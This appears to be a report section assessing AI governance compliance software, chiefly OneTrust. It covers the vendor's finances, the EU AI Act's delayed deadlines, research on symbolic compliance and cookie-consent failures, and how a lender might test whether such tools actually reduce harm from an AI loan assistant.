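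Vendors still treat a place in these reports as an award. Trustible (2026) issued a press release about an "Honorable Mention" from Gartner, meaning Gartner named the company without scoring it. Monitaur's *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* takes its title from three labels, one each from Gartner, Forrester and Chartis. Above its Forrester result, Credo AI invites readers to estimate the savings from switching. Truyo's announcement ends with Gartner's standard warning that its publications are opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

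### Customers, revenue and a possible sale

OneTrust is large for this market, mostly because of its privacy business. AdExchanger's *Winning In The Privacy Biz; Monopoly Money* (2025), citing a report by the technology news site The Information, put its revenue at half a billion dollars from July 2024 to July 2025. Growth was slowing because companies that had already set up their GDPR programmes felt less urgency. AdExchanger added that much of OneTrust's early growth came from Google account executives recommending it to website publishers as a privacy partner. Those customers wanted software to manage cookie consent, and many may never need an AI inventory.

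In its June 2026 press release about the Gartner ranking, OneTrust (2026) claims "thousands of companies" as customers, including over half of the Fortune 500. It gives no separate figure for AI Governance. It names two customers under a heading about using the AI product. Blackbaud, which makes software for charities, uses the product to follow the NIST framework and connects it to Databricks. The release describes Lumen Technologies, a network company, as using OneTrust to scale its "privacy operations", and doesn't mention Lumen's AI systems. Even with Kuehne + Nagel, this is a short list of named users for a three-year-old product. A lender should ask for references from companies that have put an AI system through the whole process, as well as from privacy customers.

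Investors valued OneTrust at $5.1 billion in December 2020 and $4.5 billion in July 2023, a fall of about 12%. The Information also gave the lower figure in a November 2025 headline, *OneTrust, Privacy Startup Last Valued at $4.5 Billion, Discusses Private Equity Sale*. The higher figure deserves a little more caution because it comes from a history of the funding rounds by Captain Compliance, a competitor. At $4.5 billion, a buyer would pay about nine times the revenue that AdExchanger reported.

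AdExchanger described OneTrust's options as a sale or a stock-market listing. Neither had been reported as complete by early December 2026. In April the company appointed Doug Owens, who has worked at companies owned by private equity firms, as finance chief (OneTrust, 2026). That experience would help in a sale, but it is common among finance chiefs at software companies of this size, so his appointment is weak evidence that a deal is close.

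A change of owner would matter to the lender because the lender would have years of approvals and test results stored in the software. New owners often raise prices or drop products that sell poorly, and several of OneTrust's announced AI features are not finished. The lender can protect itself by negotiating the right to export its full records, including the decision log, in a format that another product can read.

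### Market size and the EU's new deadline

AI governance is still a small market. Gartner puts current spending at about $492 million and expects it to pass $1 billion by 2030, according to Holistic AI. If the first figure is for 2026, that means growth of at least 19% a year. The whole market is about as large as OneTrust's annual revenue, so winning a tenth of it would bring the company roughly $49 million. The AI product could restore some of OneTrust's growth, but privacy software will probably bring in most of its revenue for years.

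Demand depends partly on legal deadlines, as it did with the GDPR. The most important one for AI has just moved. The EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, six days before that date, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The current dates are:

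- 2 December 2026 for new bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse;
- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment;
- 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the first two dates and the delay of other high-risk rules into 2028. The loan assistant is in the second group, so its deadline was delayed by 16 months. The delay does not affect the lender's GDPR duties, such as the DPIA.

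Vendors will probably lose some urgent sales because of the delay, since companies that planned to buy in a hurry in spring 2026 can now wait. OneTrust has already seen demand fall when a compliance deadline became less pressing. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the change as a general pause. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market, so an American lender with European customers cannot ignore the new date.

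Forrester reports that California has enacted laws that set expectations for organisations that assess and audit AI. These laws should make well-kept evidence more valuable. Forrester finds that only 42% of AI decision-makers say their organisation's official AI strategy includes governance, so many potential customers have yet to decide what they need. Companies in a OneTrust survey reported by Pogorelec expect to spend more on governance, though OneTrust, as a vendor, has a reason to publish that result.

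The later date makes it easier for the lender to buy carefully, because it has almost a year before the rules on credit assessment apply. In that time it can run the loan assistant through two competing products, compare their records with what loan officers did, and find out whether CORIE has become something it can use.

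## Whether compliance software makes AI safer or mainly records decisions

A lender trying out two products needs to decide beforehand what it wants from them. Governance software can improve records, so the lender can show who approved the loan assistant and why. It can change decisions, for instance when a reviewer holds the assistant back because nobody has tested its refusals. It can also reduce harm, so that the assistant turns away fewer good borrowers and leaks less of their data. Better records don't guarantee better decisions, and a changed decision does little good if the reviewer demands the wrong safeguard.

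OneTrust's software can clearly improve records, because it stores every approval with a name, a time and a reason. It is much harder to find out whether customers then decide differently or cause less harm. Most of the useful evidence is about cookie banners and workplace safety rather than AI.

### Waldman's argument about privacy vendors

The main sceptical argument concerns symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts the forms and procedures that a law suggests without achieving the law's purpose. The argument is older than most AI governance software. In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Waldman (2020) asked why privacy laws were growing more comprehensive without protecting people's privacy. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and vendor executives, studied product demonstrations, and concluded that people were mistaking training sessions, audits and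 paper trails for real adherence to the law.

The idea goes back to the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to prevent it. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity" because the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

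A compliance software vendor has to turn a broad legal duty into questions and tick boxes, and all its customers may then adopt its reading of the law. Waldman accepts in *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection* that outside experts can help companies comply, especially start-ups. The danger begins when a tool contains the vendor's own interpretation of the law, because the public can see almost nothing of how the vendor arrived at it.

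As a minor example, OneTrust cites the wrong article of the AI Act for monitoring AI systems after release. In the adopted Act, that article covers the informed consent of people who take part in real-world tests. If a product template contained the same mistake, every customer using it would file monitoring evidence under a rule about consent.

Interviews and demonstrations are good evidence of how symbolic compliance comes about, but they can't show how common it is or whether the same companies would have protected privacy better without the software. OneTrust's older cookie-banner business can be tested more directly, because anyone can click "reject" and check which cookies remain.

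### Honda's cookie banner

In March 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency fined American Honda Motor $632,500. The agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) identifies OneTrust as the supplier of the cookie tool on Honda's websites. Visitors had to click twice to refuse advertising cookies, once to switch them off and once to confirm, but could allow them again with one click on "Allow All". The agency found that this design broke California's rules, which forbid making the more private choice longer or harder than the less private one. It did not allege that the tool ignored or misrecorded anyone's choice.

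The agency held only Honda responsible, and OneTrust was not a party to the case. The order doesn't specify who chose the layout, though WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, interprets the order as alleging that Honda configured the tool that way. Honda agreed to add a "Reject All" button but did not admit liability.

Most of the fine had nothing to do with the banner. The agency attributed $382,500 to the way Honda handled privacy requests that arrived through its web form:

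- 119 people had to give more information than necessary;
- 20 people had their requests denied because Honda wrongly demanded proof of identity;
- 14 people had to confirm directly with Honda that someone else could act for them.

That makes 153 cases at $2,500 each, which matches the basic maximum per violation in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Honda Settles With CPPA Over Privacy Violations* (2025). The other $250,000 covers everything else, including the banner and Honda's failure to produce contracts with the advertising companies that received its visitors' data. A missing contract is partly a record-keeping failure that a well-kept vendor inventory should reveal, so on that point the case favours compliance software.

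Two months later the agency found that the clothing retailer Todd Snyder had used privacy tools "without knowing their limitations or validating their operation", as Bloomberg Law's *Companies Sought Help From Privacy Vendors. They Still Got Fined* reports. Like these companies, the lender could buy a tool to help with a legal duty, but it would still have to check that the tool works.

### Whether opt-outs take effect

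A consent banner stores the visitor's choice in a cookie, but other code has to act on that choice. OneTrust's script must load before the website's trackers, and the site's developers often have to label each tracker with a category so the script can block it. Any tracker the script misses loads regardless of the visitor's choice. *Gaps in website opt out functionality under the microscope in privacy enforcement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes these platforms as "built to manage consent, not to implement user choice".

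Researchers have measured how often a visitor's cookie choice fails to take effect. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, accepted cookies on popular websites and then withdrew their consent. Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, used an automated browser to reject every cookie category it could on about 1,300 sites, then visited more pages and recorded which cookies the sites still used. Churchill (2026), in a study for the consent-software vendor ConsentStack, clicked "Reject" on 741 sites.

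| Study | Banner suppliers | What counted as a failure | Sites that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kancherla and colleagues | OneTrust | The stored record still showed consent after the visitor withdrew it | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | OneTrust and Cookiebot | The site used a cookie that the visitor had rejected | 88% from California, 86% from Ireland |
| Churchill | OneTrust, Cookiebot, Ketch and CookieYes | A tracker kept running after the visitor clicked "Reject" | 24% |

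The last two results probably differ largely because the studies counted different things. Tang and colleagues pooled ten crawls from October 2024, so a single rejected cookie with personal information in any of them could be enough to count a site as ignoring the rejection. They reproduced about 92% of the ignored rejections in a sample they checked by hand. Churchill counted only trackers that kept running. Neither study's totals separate OneTrust from the other suppliers, so they can't show whether OneTrust's customers do better or worse than Cookiebot's.

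The OneTrust figure in the first row covers only the record, which was correct on about six sites in seven. Sites did worse at deleting cookies. Kancherla and colleagues also examined 120 of the most popular sites, with and without consent software, and 69 of them kept their advertising and analytics cookies after the visitor withdrew consent. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Waldman's argument that companies can keep their paperwork in better order than their actual practices.

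Tang and colleagues trace most cases of websites ignoring a user's rejection of cookies to developers who did not install the banner's code correctly, but they also blame the suppliers. OneTrust's template for California can treat a click or a move to the next page as "Accept All Cookies", and the suppliers' dashboards let customers test which layout gets the most consent. Not every failure in the study is illegal, because privacy laws differ and some allow companies to use personal data without consent.

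In another audit, the privacy firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian internet address, using a browser signal that tells sites not to sell or share the visitor's data. The Markup reported in *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) that one product meant to help sites comply failed to honour the signal more than 90% of the time. The Markup doesn't name the product, so the result isn't evidence against OneTrust. webXray also criticised Google's and Microsoft's trackers, and both companies dispute the findings.

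None of this proves that sites would be better without the software. Kancherla and colleagues found that only 36 of 158 leading sites had none of the problems they looked for in withdrawal screens and cookies, but sites with a consent platform passed more often than those without one. The platform may have helped, or companies that take privacy seriously may be more likely to buy one.

The lender's control "a loan officer reviews every refusal" could fail in the same way as a banner. The governance software is separate from the loan system, so it may show a passed test while refusals go out unread. The lender can check by pulling 50 recent refusals and looking for signs that someone reviewed each one before it went out.

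### How closely anyone checks

Companies have less reason to make such controls work if nobody inspects them. Stan (2026) argues in *Collibra acquires Munich's trail ML to automate AI governance* (The Next Web) that automated compliance sells because "the duty is heavy and the checking is thin". Stan notes that the European Commission's enforcement unit has 36 people, although the Commission can demand evaluations, restrict market access and fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

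That unit covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It might inspect the company that made the lender's model, but national authorities will supervise most of the systems that OneTrust's customers use. For a bank, that authority will usually be its financial supervisor. The figure of 36 is therefore weak evidence of how likely anyone is to inspect the loan assistant.

The argument may still be right. If a company expects a regulator to look only at documents, it has a reason to buy the cheapest documentation that will pass. It has a reason to make the control work if it expects the regulator to test the system, as California did by counting clicks on Honda's banner. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to the loan assistant until December 2027, so nobody yet knows which kind of inspection lenders will face.

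### What an inventory and an approval step can change

Compliance software may make AI safer by helping a company keep track of its systems, because it can't repair or switch off a system it doesn't know it has. The company also needs someone whose job is to act. In *What AI governance demands of the teams putting it into practice*, Houlihan, who works for Ireland's investment agency, recommends linking each use of AI to a responsible owner, a risk assessment and the evidence behind its approval. He adds that human oversight requires the power to stop an action, and warns that a purchasing review may reveal little about an AI feature that the supplier adds later. This is an opinion article, but the reasoning is sound, and an up-to-date inventory could reduce the risk from features added later.

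An approval step changes decisions only if reviewers sometimes refuse or demand changes. The lender could ask a vendor's reference customers how many proposals their reviewers rejected, altered or sent back in the past year. If a customer approved all 200 of its proposals unchanged, its reviewers probably approved them without much scrutiny, though its teams may have become very good at writing proposals.

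The most favourable figure comes from Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), which reports that organisations using these platforms were 3.4 times as likely as others to govern AI highly effectively. Gartner surveyed 360 organisations in the second quarter of 2025. It does not explain how it measured effectiveness or give the underlying percentages, so the ratio could mean 34% against 10%, or 68% against 20%.

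Gartner (2025) appears to describe the same survey, with 360 respondents at organisations with at least 250 staff, so the respondents probably gave the effectiveness scores themselves. A manager who has just bought an expensive platform has reason to rate the programme highly. Well-run companies may also be more likely both to buy the software and to govern AI well. Gartner also found that organisations which regularly audit their AI systems are over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI, which is consistent with good management explaining part of both results. The 3.4 figure is therefore weak evidence that platforms improve decisions, and it does not measure harm.

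OneTrust's own survey provides little evidence that compliance software makes AI safer. OneTrust reported that 87% of respondents' organisations encourage agents and only 47% have clear controls, which means at least 40% encourage agents without clear controls. But the announcement, which IT Business Net carried, gives no sample size or method. OneTrust also announced no figures comparing how often agents caused trouble in organisations with and without controls.

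### Lessons from workplace safety

Stronger evidence that management procedures can reduce harm comes from factories and other workplaces. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, a health and safety standard that requires companies to adopt certain processes but sets no limit on injuries. The study combines certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces.

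The researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose two factories each have ten injuries a year. After one gains certification, its injuries fall to seven, while the other's fall to nine because the whole industry is becoming safer. The researchers would attribute two of the three avoided injuries to certification. From the real data, they estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

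They also found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Matching adjusts for recorded differences between workplaces, but it can miss others, such as a new manager who both applies for the certificate and replaces dangerous machines. Smaller studies in other countries have not always found a benefit. Even so, this is much better evidence than Gartner's survey, because it tracks injuries at workplaces over time. It is also evidence against the broadest sceptical claim, that required procedures are only paperwork.

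The comparison with AI holds in part. A company using a governance platform lists hazards, assigns responsibility and keeps proof, as it would under OHSAS 18001. But an outside body certified the workplaces in the study, whereas a company can buy OneTrust without anyone checking how it uses the software. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is a closer match. Injuries are also easier to count than most harms from AI. If the assistant wrongly refuses a good borrower, that refusal looks like any other in the lender's data. Safety managers know that a guard on a saw prevents cuts, but there is less agreement on which safeguards make an AI model fair or reliable. The study makes it plausible that governance software could reduce harm, but it is not a reason to expect the same 20% reduction.

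Research on responsible-AI tools has mostly not addressed such questions. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024) reviewed 37 publications on the evaluation of these tools, including checklists, documentation templates and software. Most of the evaluations focused on whether people found a tool usable rather than whether it changed how they built AI. Ojewale and colleagues (2025) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and examined hundreds of audit tools. They found many tools for setting standards and testing systems, but less help with discovering harms or holding companies to account. For the lender, a usability study could show that product managers finish the intake form quickly, but not that the form led anyone to fix the loan assistant.

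### What blocking an action adds

Unlike a questionnaire, runtime enforcement can directly change what an AI system does. If CORIE works as OneTrust describes, it stops a forbidden request before the model receives the data, and the record of the refusal is a by-product. The loan assistant would then never get the applicant's marketing profile, even if the product manager had filled in the intake form carelessly.

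Software that checks an AI system's tool calls can't stop a request that bypasses the check, just as a cookie banner can't block a tracker that loads outside its control. If an engineer gives a lender's AI loan assistant a password for direct access to the customer database, the log may show no violations because the requests never went through the check. A clean log is reassuring only if the lender also knows that every route to the data passes through the check.

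The lender could test the software before relying on it by having the assistant make 100 requests that its rules forbid and 100 that they allow, through every connection the assistant has. If the software stops 95 of the forbidden requests but also 20 of the permitted ones, the data are fairly safe, but loan officers will soon look for a way around the check. A dashboard that showed only the total number of blocked requests, 115, would not separate the correct blocks from the mistaken ones.

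Software that enforces a rule perfectly can still allow discrimination if the rule is flawed. Suppose the lender's policy lets the assistant use an applicant's postcode, and the postcode is a close proxy for ethnic origin. The software will allow the request every time and keep thorough evidence that it followed the policy. Someone has to notice the pattern in the refused applications, for example with the approval-rate comparison in IBM's tools, and then change the rule.

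Enforcement also doesn't change what the model learned in training. If the supplier trained the model on past lending decisions that were unfair to self-employed people, it may keep refusing them even when it uses only permitted data. The lender would have to have the model retrained, replace it, or send those applications to a loan officer.
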